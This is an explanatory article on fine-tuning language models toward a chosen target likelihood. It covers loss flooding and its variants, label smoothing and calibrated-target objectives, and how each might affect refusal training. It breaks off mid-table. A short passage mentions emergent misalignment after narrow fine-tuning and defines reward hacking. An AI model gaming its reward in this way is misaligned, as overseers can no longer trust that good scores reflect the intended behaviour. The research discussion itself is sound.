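# Training toward a target likelihood rather than maximum likelihood in safety fine-tuning

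## What does fine-tuning maximize, and what does it mean to aim for less?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and much of that work concerns safety. Safety fine-tuning instills conduct, such as declining to help with a poisoning, and removes conduct or knowledge that the model acquired earlier, such as working instructions for a weapon. To instill conduct, developers usually collect examples of the answers they want and raise the probability that the model assigns to them for as long as training runs, without setting a level that counts as high enough.

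The alternative to maximizing likelihood is to choose a target likelihood and train the model to that level and no further. A model fitted less tightly to its examples may memorize less and acquire fewer unintended habits, but it may also perform the wanted behavior less reliably. Researchers have studied early stopping and knowledge removal in some depth, but there seems to be no published test of loss flooding (explained below) in the safety fine-tuning of language models, so conclusions about it are inferred from related methods.

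### Likelihood, loss and the push toward certainty

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually appear. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners use the loss, or negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, usually averaged over tokens and measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

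In supervised fine-tuning, the loss covers only the response, with the prompt as fixed context. As Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) explain in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the standard loss compares the model's distribution with a "one-hot" target that puts probability 1 on the example's token and 0 on every other token. Minimizing this loss is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the example response.

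Gradient descent minimizes the loss. For each small batch of examples, the training program calculates how to change the model's internal numbers (its weights) to lower the loss, then moves them all slightly in that direction. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Epoch counts vary widely. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists two epochs for the open model Olmo 3, on over two million examples, and 15 for LIMO, a project with a curated set of reasoning problems.

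A language model gives each token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score as p − Q, where p is the model's probability for the token and Q is the target's. Maximum-likelihood training sets Q to 1 for the token in the example, so the slope is −0.5 when p is 0.5, −0.1 when p is 0.9, and −0.01 when p is 0.99. The slope never reaches zero, because a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinitely large score. Training on a single fixed example therefore keeps raising p toward 1, even though, as Xie and colleagues point out, the token in the example is rarely the only valid continuation.

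Fine-tuning can also make unwanted text less likely by raising the loss on it instead of lowering it. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the text. It can't fall below zero, but it grows without limit as p shrinks, so aiming for less here means choosing a probability low enough to stop at.

### One answer, or the whole population of answers

Maximum likelihood is still a sound principle. Suppose a prompt has three good one-token answers, which competent people give 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a model trains on an unlimited supply of their answers. Let p be the probability the model gives the first answer. When that answer is the target, which happens 60% of the time, the slope of the loss with respect to the answer's score is p − 1. The other 40% of the time, the slope is p. The average slope is p − 0.6, which is zero at p = 0.6. The same calculation works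 for the other two answers, so training settles at the true distribution, with an average loss of 0.90 nats, the lowest any model can achieve on new respondents.

If the dataset keeps only one respondent, who gave the first answer, the slope is always p − 1 and the fitted probability climbs past 0.6 toward 1. The rise beyond 0.6 comes entirely from fitting who happened to answer. This is the basic argument for stopping short of maximum likelihood, because on a small dataset with one answer per prompt, the training loss can fall well below what a model with perfect knowledge of the population would get.

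Real training is less extreme than the toy case for two reasons. First, a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so different answers to similar prompts keep some spread in its predictions. Second, every example in the first epoch is new, so each step on average moves the model toward the population distribution. Later epochs repeat the same examples, which makes the sample itself the target.

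*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested the optimistic half of the argument. The paper measures collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. It proves that the gap in collision probability between model and population is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model (a measure of how far apart the two distributions are). The bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.01 nats still allows a gap of 0.1, but the gap must approach zero as the divergence does.

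They then fine-tuned four models on three large opinion surveys, where many people answer each question. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median repetition rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all twelve pairings of model and survey came within 10% of the human level. Fine-tuning on small datasets could increase repetition. One model started near the human level but rose to 2.22 times that level on one survey before recovering. They also stopped training early, so the survey results reflect the combined effect of varied data and early stopping.

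Ordinary instruction data looks more like the single respondent. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six general models on Alpaca, a set of instructions paired with demonstrations, and measured the word overlap among each model's answers to the same prompt. Overlap rose in eleven of twelve comparisons. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model answering short prompts, it rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on a 100-point scale. However, judged quality rose in all twelve comparisons, so some of the lost variety was probably incoherence. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) report a related effect in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, where models' confidence matches their accuracy markedly less well after instruction tuning.

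Fitting the training data perfectly helps only if the data come from the distribution one wants. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that supervised fine-tuning reduced output diversity by 62% in one line of models and by 38% in a sister line. They attribute the larger loss to training answers that came from only two teacher models. More answers from the same two teachers would not restore the diversity. Safety data can be skewed too. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, warns that if 60% of the responses in the data are refusals when only 5% should be, the model will refuse too often.

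Diversity in a model's outputs is also not always useful. *SED-SFT* (2026), which proposes keeping diversity only at selected tokens, argues that some positions have no sensible alternative and that encouraging diversity there can lower accuracy. OpenAI likewise advises training for one or two more epochs when a task has a single ideal answer and the model is not following the data, and one or two fewer when many answers would do and the outputs have become too uniform. Refusal combines both kinds of task, because the wording can vary freely but the decision to refuse should not.

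### Four quantities that come apart

A "target likelihood" can refer to any of four things: the loss per token, the probability of one whole answer, the rate at which a behavior appears when the model generates text, or accuracy on a task. These are at best loosely correlated.

At a loss of 0.1 nats per token, a typical token has a probability of e^−0.1, or 0.905, but a particular 50-token answer has a probability of only e^−5, or about 0.7%, because the fifty token probabilities are multiplied together. At a loss of 0.01 nats per token, the same answer has a probability of e^−0.5, or about 61%. A change that would look trivial on a training chart therefore takes the model from almost never reproducing the example to reproducing it more often than not. Length matters just as much, since a 500-token answer at 0.01 nats per token again has a probability of about 0.7%.

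The average loss also doesn't show how loss is distributed across tokens. A fifty-token answer with 45 tokens at a probability of 1 and five at 0.37 has an average loss of about 0.1 nats, as does one with every token at 0.905. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), a study of training repeatedly on scarce data, reports that loss on predictable tokens drops quickly to near zero and stays there, while loss on uncertain tokens falls and then rises again.

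For safety, this unevenness can matter more than the average. A 50-token refusal with an average loss of 0.1 nats per token has a total loss of 5 nats, which means the model generates it with probability e^−5, or about 0.7%. One model might give the same probability to each of 148 different refusals, including this one, and so refuse more than 99% of the time. Another might have all 5 nats of loss on the first token, so that it gives this exact refusal 0.7% of the time and otherwise complies. Both models have the same loss on the example, and only sampling answers and counting refusals would reveal the difference.

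Accuracy usually depends only on which answer the model ranks first, not on the margin. A token with a probability of 0.51 is already the model's first choice, yet it carries a loss of 0.67 nats. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) based their method on this difference between accuracy and loss in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* After a classifier gets every training example right, further training will still drive its loss toward zero, making it more confident but no more accurate on those examples.

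Kopiczko and colleagues found a case where low training loss did not mean damage. They held the number of training updates constant and compared many passes over few reasoning examples with one pass over many. For Olmo3-7B, average accuracy on three hard benchmarks rose from 17.2% after one epoch to 38.8% after 32, by which time the model predicted every training token correctly. Training loss approached zero while loss on held-out examples climbed substantially, which are the usual signs of bad overfitting. Part of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers, 89% after 32 epochs compared with only 24% after one. Repetition helped the smaller Qwen3-4B only up to a point, as its accuracy peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

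*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports a milder form of the same split on four commercial tasks. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs, while judged task quality held steady or rose through eight. General instruction-following, which the task score did not capture, declined in about half the cases, in one from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight.

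### Four ways of aiming for less

Loss flooding is the most literal way to train toward a target likelihood. Ishida and colleagues reverse the gradient whenever the training loss falls below a chosen flood level, so the loss hovers around that level instead of sinking to zero. This controls the average loss on a batch but not how that loss is distributed across examples, and they acknowledge that a model trained this way can still memorize its training data.

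A loss threshold drops an example or token from the update once its loss falls below a set level, and does not push the loss back up. This gives finer control because it applies to each item separately, but a dropped item's loss can keep changing as training on other items changes the shared weights. One loss in Klypa and Cherednichenko's comparison, λ-PR, ignores tokens above a set probability. It produced the most varied stories of any method, but also by far the worst, with a quality score of 2.5 out of 5 for the Mistral model against 4.8 under ordinary training. λ-PR also reweights the remaining tokens, so the threshold may not be the only cause of the low quality.

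Early stopping means ending training, or choosing an earlier checkpoint, based on a measurement other than the final training loss, such as validation loss or a test of the model's behavior. It controls how long training lasts but doesn't set a target for the likelihood. Ishida and colleagues object that the best epoch in one run may not be the best in the next, because batch order and other random choices differ.

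Calibrated-target objectives change where the loss reaches its minimum. In Xie and colleagues' scheme, the target gives the example's token a chosen share of the probability and spreads the rest over alternatives. If that share is 0.9 and the token gets none of the remainder, the slope p − Q is zero at p = 0.9, so training stops pushing the probability higher. Label smoothing is a familiar example, and some forms of preference training similarly set a finite margin between two answers. These objectives control the probability at which each token settles, which is different from controlling a behavior. If every token in a 50-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.5%.

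Whether it is worth training toward a target likelihood depends on the harms this prevents, and some harms are more directly related to likelihood than others. Memorization is the most directly related, because a model that reproduces a training passage word for word has, by definition, given that passage a high likelihood. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) tracks partial copying after every epoch as an early warning of memorization.

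Unwanted generalization is even less directly related to the training loss, because the bad behavior appears on prompts outside the training set and the loss is computed only on that set. One example is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) try to prevent it by choosing earlier checkpoints.

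Reward hacking is the problem least related to training toward a target likelihood. It means scoring well on a measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own outputs and there may be no example answer whose likelihood one could cap. In that case, aiming for less has to mean limiting how far training moves the model from its starting point.

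## How do loss flooding and loss thresholds hold training at a chosen level?

Ishida and colleagues implement loss flooding with one added line of code, which replaces the average training loss L with |L − b| + b, where b is the flood level. Above b, this equals L, so training proceeds as usual. Below b, it equals 2b − L, so minimizing it raises L back toward b. A one-sided loss threshold instead uses max(L, b), which is constant below b, so its gradient there is zero.

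### One step down and one step up

A toy model with a single weight w shows how flooding behaves near the level. Its loss is w²/2, so the gradient is w, and the flood level is 0.5. The learning rate η, which multiplies the gradient to give the size of each step, is 0.1. If w starts at 1.05, the loss is 0.551, above the level, so gradient descent subtracts 0.105 and brings w to 0.945. The loss is now 0.447, below the level, so the next step increases the loss. It adds 0.0945 to w, which brings w to 1.0395 and the loss to 0.540.

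The loss keeps crossing the flood level like this for as long as training runs. Near an ordinary minimum, the steps shrink because the gradient approaches zero. Nothing forces the gradient to zero at the flood level, so the weights keep moving while the loss stays roughly constant. The two steps also don't quite cancel, since w ends 1% below where it started.

Under max(L, b), the toy model would move to 0.945 on the first step and stay there. If every step uses the full dataset and plain gradient descent, a one-sided threshold has the same effect as stopping training the first time the loss drops below b. Optimizers used for language models also have momentum, a running average of recent gradients, so in practice the weights would keep moving a little after that point.

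### What changes when training uses small batches

In practice, a training program compares b with the average loss of each small batch, not of the whole dataset. Suppose b is 0.25 and a dataset splits into two equal-sized batches with average losses of 0.10 and 0.40. The average loss over the dataset is already 0.25, so the full-batch flooded loss is at its minimum of 0.25. But the flooded loss on each separate batch is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, so training continues, raising the loss on the first batch and lowering it on the second.

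This happens because deviations on opposite sides of b cancel when averaged, but their absolute values do not. The average of the absolute values of several numbers is never smaller than the absolute value of the numbers' average (a case of Jensen's inequality), so the mini-batch version minimizes an upper bound on the full-batch objective, as Ishida and colleagues point out. The two are equal only when all the batches lie on the same side of b.

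*iFlood* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the gap widens as batches get smaller. With one example per batch, flooding pushes the loss on every example toward b, which is much stricter than holding the average there. Batch size therefore helps determine the training objective, although most people would choose it based on memory and speed.

### Flooding against early stopping

The original 2020 experiments used classifiers far smaller than a current language model. In one set, Ishida and colleagues trained networks for 500 epochs on artificial two-class problems with as few as 100 training points, after flipping 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels at random. They tried flood levels from 0 to 0.50 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They chose the early-stopping checkpoint the same way. With 10% of labels flipped, average test accuracy over ten trials was as follows.

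| Problem | Ordinary training | Early stopping | Flooding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 78.4% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| Spiral | 82.4% | 84.5% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| Sinusoid | 78.5% | 83.9% | 85.8% | 85.1% |

Flooding did better than early stopping on all three problems, and combining the two made little further difference. On the sinusoid, however, early stopping alone gave about three quarters of the improvement. With 1% of labels flipped, flooding and ordinary training scored almost the same on that problem, at 94.7% and 94.6%.

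The gains on standard image datasets were smaller, mostly under one percentage point. The largest was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With data augmentation and a decaying learning rate, flooding raised accuracy there from 88.05% to 89.61%, while early stopping alone gave 88.06%. With neither augmentation nor decay, flooding was slightly worse than ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. In two of the settings, the best level found in the search was zero, which means no flooding.

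*AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reported less favorable results for flooding in a later comparison that gave every method early stopping and averaged three runs. On CIFAR-100, flooding reached 55.9% accuracy against 56.6% for the baseline, and 61.0% against 61.5% when both used a penalty on large weights. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the two were within a tenth of a point of each other. Flooding did help models that forecast the timing of events, cutting one model's error on Uber pickups from 75.8 to 64.3.

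So the advantage over early stopping looks real when many labels are wrong, but doubtful when the labels are clean. This is roughly as expected, because a model can only reach a low training loss on many wrong labels by memorizing the errors.

### Does flooding find flatter solutions?

Ishida and colleagues suggested that a model whose weights keep changing while its loss stays constant would drift into a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Many researchers associate flat regions with good performance on new data. The toy model's 1% shortfall is a small example of this drift.

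Write g(w) for the gradient at weights w. A descent step from w₀ gives w₁ = w₀ − ηg(w₀), and an ascent step from there gives w₂ = w₁ + ηg(w₁). Adding the two,

w₂ = w₀ − η[g(w₀) − g(w₁)].

The two gradients differ only because the weights moved by ηg(w₀) in between. To a first approximation, the difference is ηHg(w₀), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The net movement is therefore about −η²Hg(w₀). Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient, this becomes

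w₂ ≈ w₀ − (η²/2)∇‖g(w₀)‖².

Two opposite steps on the loss therefore amount to one much smaller descent step on the steepness of the loss. In the toy model, the formula predicts a drop of 0.01 × 1.05, or 0.0105, which matches the result exactly. The toy model has only one weight, so it can't move to a flatter point with the same loss. A large network has many weight settings with a loss near b, and the drift moves the weights toward settings where the loss is less steep.

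Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* that, in full-batch training with flooding, each pair of steps across the level equals a finite-difference version of descent on the squared gradient norm (one that estimates a derivative by comparing two nearby points). An ascent followed by a descent gives the "forward" version, and the reverse order gives the "backward" one. They found that the forward version generalizes better when used on its own as a regularizer. That finding is hard to apply to flooding, though, because a strictly alternating run can be divided into pairs either way.

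They also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with a flood level of 0.05. The loss neared that level around the tenth epoch, and the gradient norm then began to fall. A higher initial learning rate led to a lower final norm, as implied by the formula, in which the strength of the effect depends on η.

The mechanism is therefore real, but it may explain less about accuracy than it first appears to.

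Ordinary training without flooding ended with a gradient norm near zero at every learning rate Karakida and colleagues tried, so a small gradient can't be what distinguishes flooding from ordinary training. Xie, Wang and colleagues found that gradients stayed larger under flooding than under their own variant, which was more accurate. Holland and Nakatani (2023) note in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* that a model can also generalize well without being in a flat region.

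Small batches weaken the argument further. If the descent step uses batch A and the ascent step uses batch B, the net movement is −η[g_A(w₀) − g_B(w₁)]. The two gradients don't cancel because they come from different data, which leaves a term proportional to η that will usually be much larger than the one proportional to η². The pair of steps then mainly fits the harder batch better and the easier batch worse.

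Fine-tuning also uses small learning rates. At η = 0.1, plausible for image networks, η²/2 is 0.005. At η = 0.00002, one of the rates Xie, Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune a language model, η²/2 is 0.0000000002. They used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the formula doesn't carry over directly, but it gives little reason to expect a strong pull toward flat regions.

There is some direct evidence that time spent at the chosen level matters. Ishida and colleagues compared the model when a batch's loss first fell below b with the same model at the end of training. The later model had a lower and flatter test loss, although its training loss was still near b. A one-sided threshold on the full-batch loss would have stopped training close to the earlier point.

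### Which loss stays at the level?

Suppose a batch has two one-token answers with losses of 0.02 and 0.40, and the flood level b is 0.25. The model gives the first answer a probability of 0.98 and the second 0.67. Their average loss is 0.21, which is below b, so flooding takes a gradient ascent step on the whole batch. That step lowers the likelihood of both answers, including the second, which the model hasn't yet learned properly.

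The poorly learned answer in fact takes most of the damage. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.02 for the first answer and 0.33 for the second. Flooding responds to the first answer being too likely by pushing about 17 times harder on the second. (Shared weights complicate this, since a step driven by one answer can also help or hurt the other.)

iFlood, the variant from Xie, Wang and colleagues, applies the absolute value to each example before averaging. The first answer then gets an ascent step and the second a descent step. With a level of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, almost all individual losses ended up close to the level under iFlood, whereas under flooding a considerable share lay far from it. Flooding also made results less repeatable. Across ten CIFAR-10 models, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.29 points with flooding, 0.19 with iFlood and 0.16 with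 neither.

Holding every example at the same loss has a drawback, because a model should be more confident about some examples than others. Under iFlood, a mislabeled picture settles at the same loss as an obvious one. Bae and colleagues show this on CIFAR-10. They also find that iFlood distorts high confidence values, since it discourages probabilities above e^−b.

AdaFlood, a method from Bae and colleagues, sets a separate loss level for each example. It trains auxiliary networks on part of the data and records the probability each one gives to the correct label of examples it wasn't trained on. The target probability is a weighted average of this probability and 1, with the weight set by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the auxiliary network gives a label a probability of 0.30 and γ is 0.5, the target probability is 0.65 and the loss level is 0.43 nats. Easy examples get levels near zero,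 while strange or mislabeled ones keep a high loss. AdaFlood had the highest average accuracy on all three image datasets that Bae and colleagues tested, and beat the baseline by up to about 0.8 points.

SoftAD, from Holland and Nakatani, works example by example but replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual one. It multiplies each example's gradient by x/√(x² + 1), where x is the example's loss minus the level. In the two-answer batch the multipliers are −0.22 and +0.15, so training weakly raises the first answer's loss and weakly lowers the second's. An example exactly at the level has no effect on the update, and even an outlier's multiplier never exceeds 1. On CIFAR-10, the gap between test and training loss after the final epoch was 3.27 nats for ordinary training, 1.24 for flooding and 1.17 for SoftAD. Accuracy was similar across the methods.

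A one-sided threshold can also apply to the batch average or to each example. A threshold on the batch average skips this batch entirely, which leaves the second answer's likelihood unchanged. A per-example threshold skips only the first answer and keeps training the second.

| Rule | What it holds at a level | Answer with loss 0.02 | Answer with loss 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Batch average | Pushed down | Pushed down harder |
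| iFlood | Each example | Pushed down | Pushed up |
| AdaFlood | Each example, at its own level | Depends on its level | Depends on its level |
| SoftAD | Each example, with soft steps | Pushed down weakly | Pushed up weakly |
| max(L, b) on the batch | Nothing once below b | No push | No push |
| max(L, b) on each example | Nothing once below b | No push | Pushed up |

"Pushed up" and "pushed down" refer to the likelihood of the answer. The one-sided rows follow from the formula alone, since there seems to be no published comparison of max(L, b) with flooding. Such a comparison would separate the benefit of stopping at a loss level from the benefit of reversing the gradient below it.

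### How to choose the level

All of these methods need someone to choose a level, usually by trial and error. Ishida and colleagues tried 11 levels from 0 to 0.10 on the image datasets and chose the one with the best validation accuracy. Doing 11 training runs for each setup is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

When labels are noisy, theory gives a rough guide to choosing the level. With 10% of the labels flipped in a two-class problem, a model that uses the true rule and the noise rate still has an average loss of 0.33 nats on the noisy labels. With 1% flipped, the average is 0.06. The levels that validation picked for the sinusoid averaged 0.25 and 0.05, somewhat below these values but also higher when more labels were flipped. For iFlood, Xie, Wang and colleagues derive a level of −ln(1 − α), where α is the share of wrong labels. At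 10%, this gives 0.11, which is lower than 0.33 because the level applies to each example separately and leaves out the large losses that a model using the true rule would have on the wrong labels.

Outside such controlled cases, nobody knows the floor. Holland and Nakatani list the choice of threshold as their biggest unsolved limitation, and the best value in their experiments depended heavily on the method. On CIFAR-100, the thresholds selected by validation averaged 0.01 for flooding and 0.22 for SoftAD.

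In *Flooding-X*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tried to determine the flood level from the training run itself. They measure whether gradients from different batches point in similar directions. While the gradients agree, a step on one batch tends to help the others. Once the gradients start to conflict, the model is fitting some batches at the expense of others, and the researchers use the training loss at that point as the flood level.

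A safety developer would have to choose the flood level using tests of behavior, such as refusal rates on new harmful requests and compliance rates on harmless ones, rather than validation accuracy. Flooding would then depend on the quality of those tests, just as early stopping does.

### From text classifiers to refusals

Most published tests on text use BERT, an older language model that researchers fine-tune to classify text. Xie, Wang and colleagues averaged five runs on each of three tasks. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive was 91.88% without flooding, 91.86% with it and 92.09% with iFlood. Flooding raised accuracy from 90.40% to 91.14% at spotting duplicate questions, and from 90.79% to 91.43% at matching questions with answers. The benefit was clearer with noisy labels, and Bae and colleagues also found that all the flooding methods beat ordinary training on film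 reviews with corrupted labels.

The result closest to a safety concern comes from Liu and colleagues, who attacked BERT classifiers with TextFooler, a program that swaps important words for synonyms until the classifier's output changes. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on attacked film reviews was 10.8%. Flooding raised it to 26.4% and Flooding-X to 34.9%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed around 93%. Training on adversarial examples, the standard defense, reached 15.4% to 19.6% and took roughly four to eight times as long per epoch.

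Those are large improvements, but every model compared came from the last epoch, so it's unclear how much early stopping would have achieved. Also, Flooding-X differs from flooding only in how it picks the flood level b, and Liu and colleagues had already searched for the best level in steps of 0.01. A further gain of 8.5 points therefore means that the result is either extremely sensitive to the level or varies a good deal between runs.

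Some advice on fine-tuning BERT is instead to train until the loss is almost zero. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) cites a 2021 recommendation to do this, over many iterations, as a baseline that is hard to beat.

None of these experiments uses a model that generates text, so they can't measure refusals or word-for-word recall of training text. Like flooding itself, the variants seem to be untested in safety fine-tuning, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

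Suppose the two answers in the batch are refusals. One declines a blunt request for a poison recipe and has a loss of 0.02. The other declines the same request disguised as chemistry homework and has a loss of 0.40. Flooding would make both refusals less likely, and it would push harder on the disguised case, where the model is already more likely to comply.

A single step like that does little harm, because the same refusal will appear later in a batch whose loss is above the level, and that step will partly strengthen it again. In a large batch, however, one refusal hardly affects the average loss, so whether it gets a descent or an ascent step depends almost entirely on the other examples. Once the loss is hovering at b, a weak refusal would get about as many ascent steps as descent steps, so it would get no stronger than it was when flooding began.

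Mixed data would cause the opposite problem. Safety examples usually make up a small part of a fine-tuning set, and ordinary open-ended answers have a much higher loss per token than a stock refusal. If a batch holds seven ordinary answers at 1.0 nats and one refusal at 0.01, its average loss is 0.88. A flood level of 0.8 would not take effect on that batch, so training would keep pushing the refusal's probability toward 1, which the developer was trying to avoid.

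Setting the level for each example solves both problems, but AdaFlood's method looks risky for safety data. An auxiliary network that hasn't seen the disguised request is likely to give the refusal a low probability, just as it would for a mislabeled example. AdaFlood would then set a high loss level for that refusal and hold its loss there, even though the hard examples in a safety dataset are often the ones the developer most wants the model to learn.

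A one-sided threshold on each example seems safer for refusals, because it never trains the model to make a correct answer less likely. But it averages the loss over tokens, so the loss on a long refusal could fall below the threshold while the model is still uncertain about the decisive first few tokens. Applying the threshold to each token would keep training the model on those tokens, but also on every arbitrary choice of words.

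## How can a target probability be written into the fine-tuning loss?

Flooding uses an ordinary loss and reverses training when that loss gets too low. A calibrated-target objective has its minimum at the probability the developer wants, so ordinary gradient descent heads there and settles. The oldest version is label smoothing, which takes a small share ε of the target away from the example's token and spreads it evenly over all V tokens in the vocabulary. The loss for one position is

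L = −(1 − ε) ln p − (ε/V) Σ ln pᵥ,

where p is the model's probability for the example's token and the sum runs over every token v, including that one. The slope with respect to the example token's score is p − (1 − ε + ε/V), so the loss is lowest when p = 1 − ε + ε/V.

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the example's token settles at a probability of 0.900001 and every other token at 0.000001. The example token's score is 13.7 above all the others, whereas ordinary training on a single fixed example would keep widening that gap indefinitely. At this point the smoothed loss is 1.48 nats, while the ordinary loss on the same token is 0.105 nats, so loss values from the two kinds of training can't be compared directly.

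Because of the even spread, a model that reached this target exactly would choose a token more or less at random 10% of the time, or about five times in a 50-token answer. But fine-tuning rarely runs long enough to reach the target, and common sampling methods discard the least likely tokens.

### What label smoothing fixes and flooding leaves free

Suppose the average loss of two tokens is at a flood level of 0.105 nats. Both tokens could have a probability of 0.9, or one could have 1.0 and the other 0.81. Flooding treats these cases alike because it fixes only the average loss. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, each token's loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9.

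Flooding and label smoothing also update the tokens differently. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70, their average loss is 0.18 nats, which is above the flooding level, so flooding raises both probabilities. Label smoothing lowers the first token's score with a push of 0.09 and raises the second's with a push of 0.20. These pushes shrink to zero as each token's probability approaches 0.9, so the probabilities can settle there instead of oscillating as they do under flooding.

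iFlood, which applies the flood level to each example, comes closer. On one-token answers with a level of 0.105, it would also hold every example at 0.9. But it says nothing about the other 10%, which stays wherever the model puts it, while label smoothing dictates where that probability goes as well. For safety training this second choice may matter more than the first.

### Choosing the share and the remainder

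In their June 2026 paper on target distributions, Xie and colleagues make both choices explicit. They write the target as

Q = γδ + (1 − γ)π,

where δ puts all its probability on the example's token, γ is the trust placed in that token, and π is a distribution over plausible alternatives. Several existing methods fit this form. The last column below gives the probability at which p − Q, the slope for the example's token, reaches zero.

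| Method | Trust γ | Where the rest goes | Where the example's token settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | Nowhere | 1 |
| Label smoothing | 1 − ε | Evenly over the vocabulary | 1 − ε + ε/V |
| KL penalty of weight λ | 1/(1 + λ) | The reference model's distribution | (1 + λr)/(1 + λ) |
| Distillation mixed with examples | 1 − c | A teacher model's distribution | 1 − c + ct |
| Target-SFT | The model's current p | A blend of model and teacher | 1, in general |

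Here r and t are the probabilities that the reference model and the teacher give the example's token. A KL penalty therefore sets a target probability below 1, even though many developers add it only to stop a model from drifting. If λ is 0.5 and the reference model gave the token a probability of 0.1, the token's probability settles at 0.70.

Xie and colleagues propose a method called Target-SFT. Ideally, γ would reflect how often a competent writer would choose this token in this context, but that can't be estimated from a dataset with one answer per prompt. They use the model's own probability p instead, reasoning that the model has already gained evidence from pretraining about which continuations are reasonable. Training mostly imitates the example when p is high and mostly follows a blend of the model's and a teacher's distributions when p is low. The blend is proportional to the model's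 probability raised to the power 1 − η times the teacher's raised to the power η. The teacher is usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

Despite its name, Target-SFT still aims for certainty. Substituting γ = p gives a slope of −(1 − p)π(y), where π(y) is the blend's probability for the example's token. This slope is zero only when p is 1 or the blend gives the token zero probability. As the model's probability p rises, the target rises too and stays above it. When p and π(y) are both 0.5, the target is 0.75, and when both reach 0.9, it is 0.99.

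Xie and colleagues tested Target-SFT in ten combinations of model and dataset, six in mathematics and four in medicine, training for one epoch and averaging accuracy over 16 sampled answers per question. Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten, beating the next best method by between 0.2 and 5.1 percentage points. The 5.1-point lead came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, trained on about 67,000 worked solutions. It scored 14.9% before training, 16.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.1% after Target-SFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the second mathematics dataset, the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is not under equal conditions, because they sampled from the Target-SFT and distillation models at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often.

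The distillation baseline is more informative about finite targets because its target stays fixed. On the same small model, Xie and colleagues varied the weight on the example's token. Accuracy was 16.7% at full weight, 18.3% at 0.8, 24.9% at 0.5 and 30.8% at 0.2, then fell to 22.8% when training followed the teacher alone. Lowering the weight to 0.2 nearly doubled accuracy, but the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of aiming well short of certainty from the benefit of the teacher's knowledge. Label smoothing would have been a useful comparison because it has a finite target and no teacher, but they didn't test it.

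### Losses that slow down without stopping

Other losses appear to aim for a probability below 1 because they reduce training on tokens the model already predicts well. Focal loss, which came from computer vision, multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ, where γ is a fixed exponent unrelated to the trust weight above. GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization) is based on a more elaborate argument about moving probability between tokens, but Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that its gradient equals that of an ordinary loss computed on a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. This copy, p^(β), is made by raising every probability to the power 1/β and rescaling the results to sum to 1. They combine focal loss and GEM in tempered focal loss.

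*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of objectives that includes the −p objective. The family's general form is (1 − p^α)/α, which becomes the ordinary loss as α approaches 0 and 1 − p when α is 1.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the example's token. Here u is 1 − p, the exponent γ is 3, β is 0.8, and all the remaining probability is on one other token. Tempered focal loss uses the multiplier g = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p, which training treats as a constant.

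| Loss | Formula | Push as p nears 1 | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −ln p | u | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
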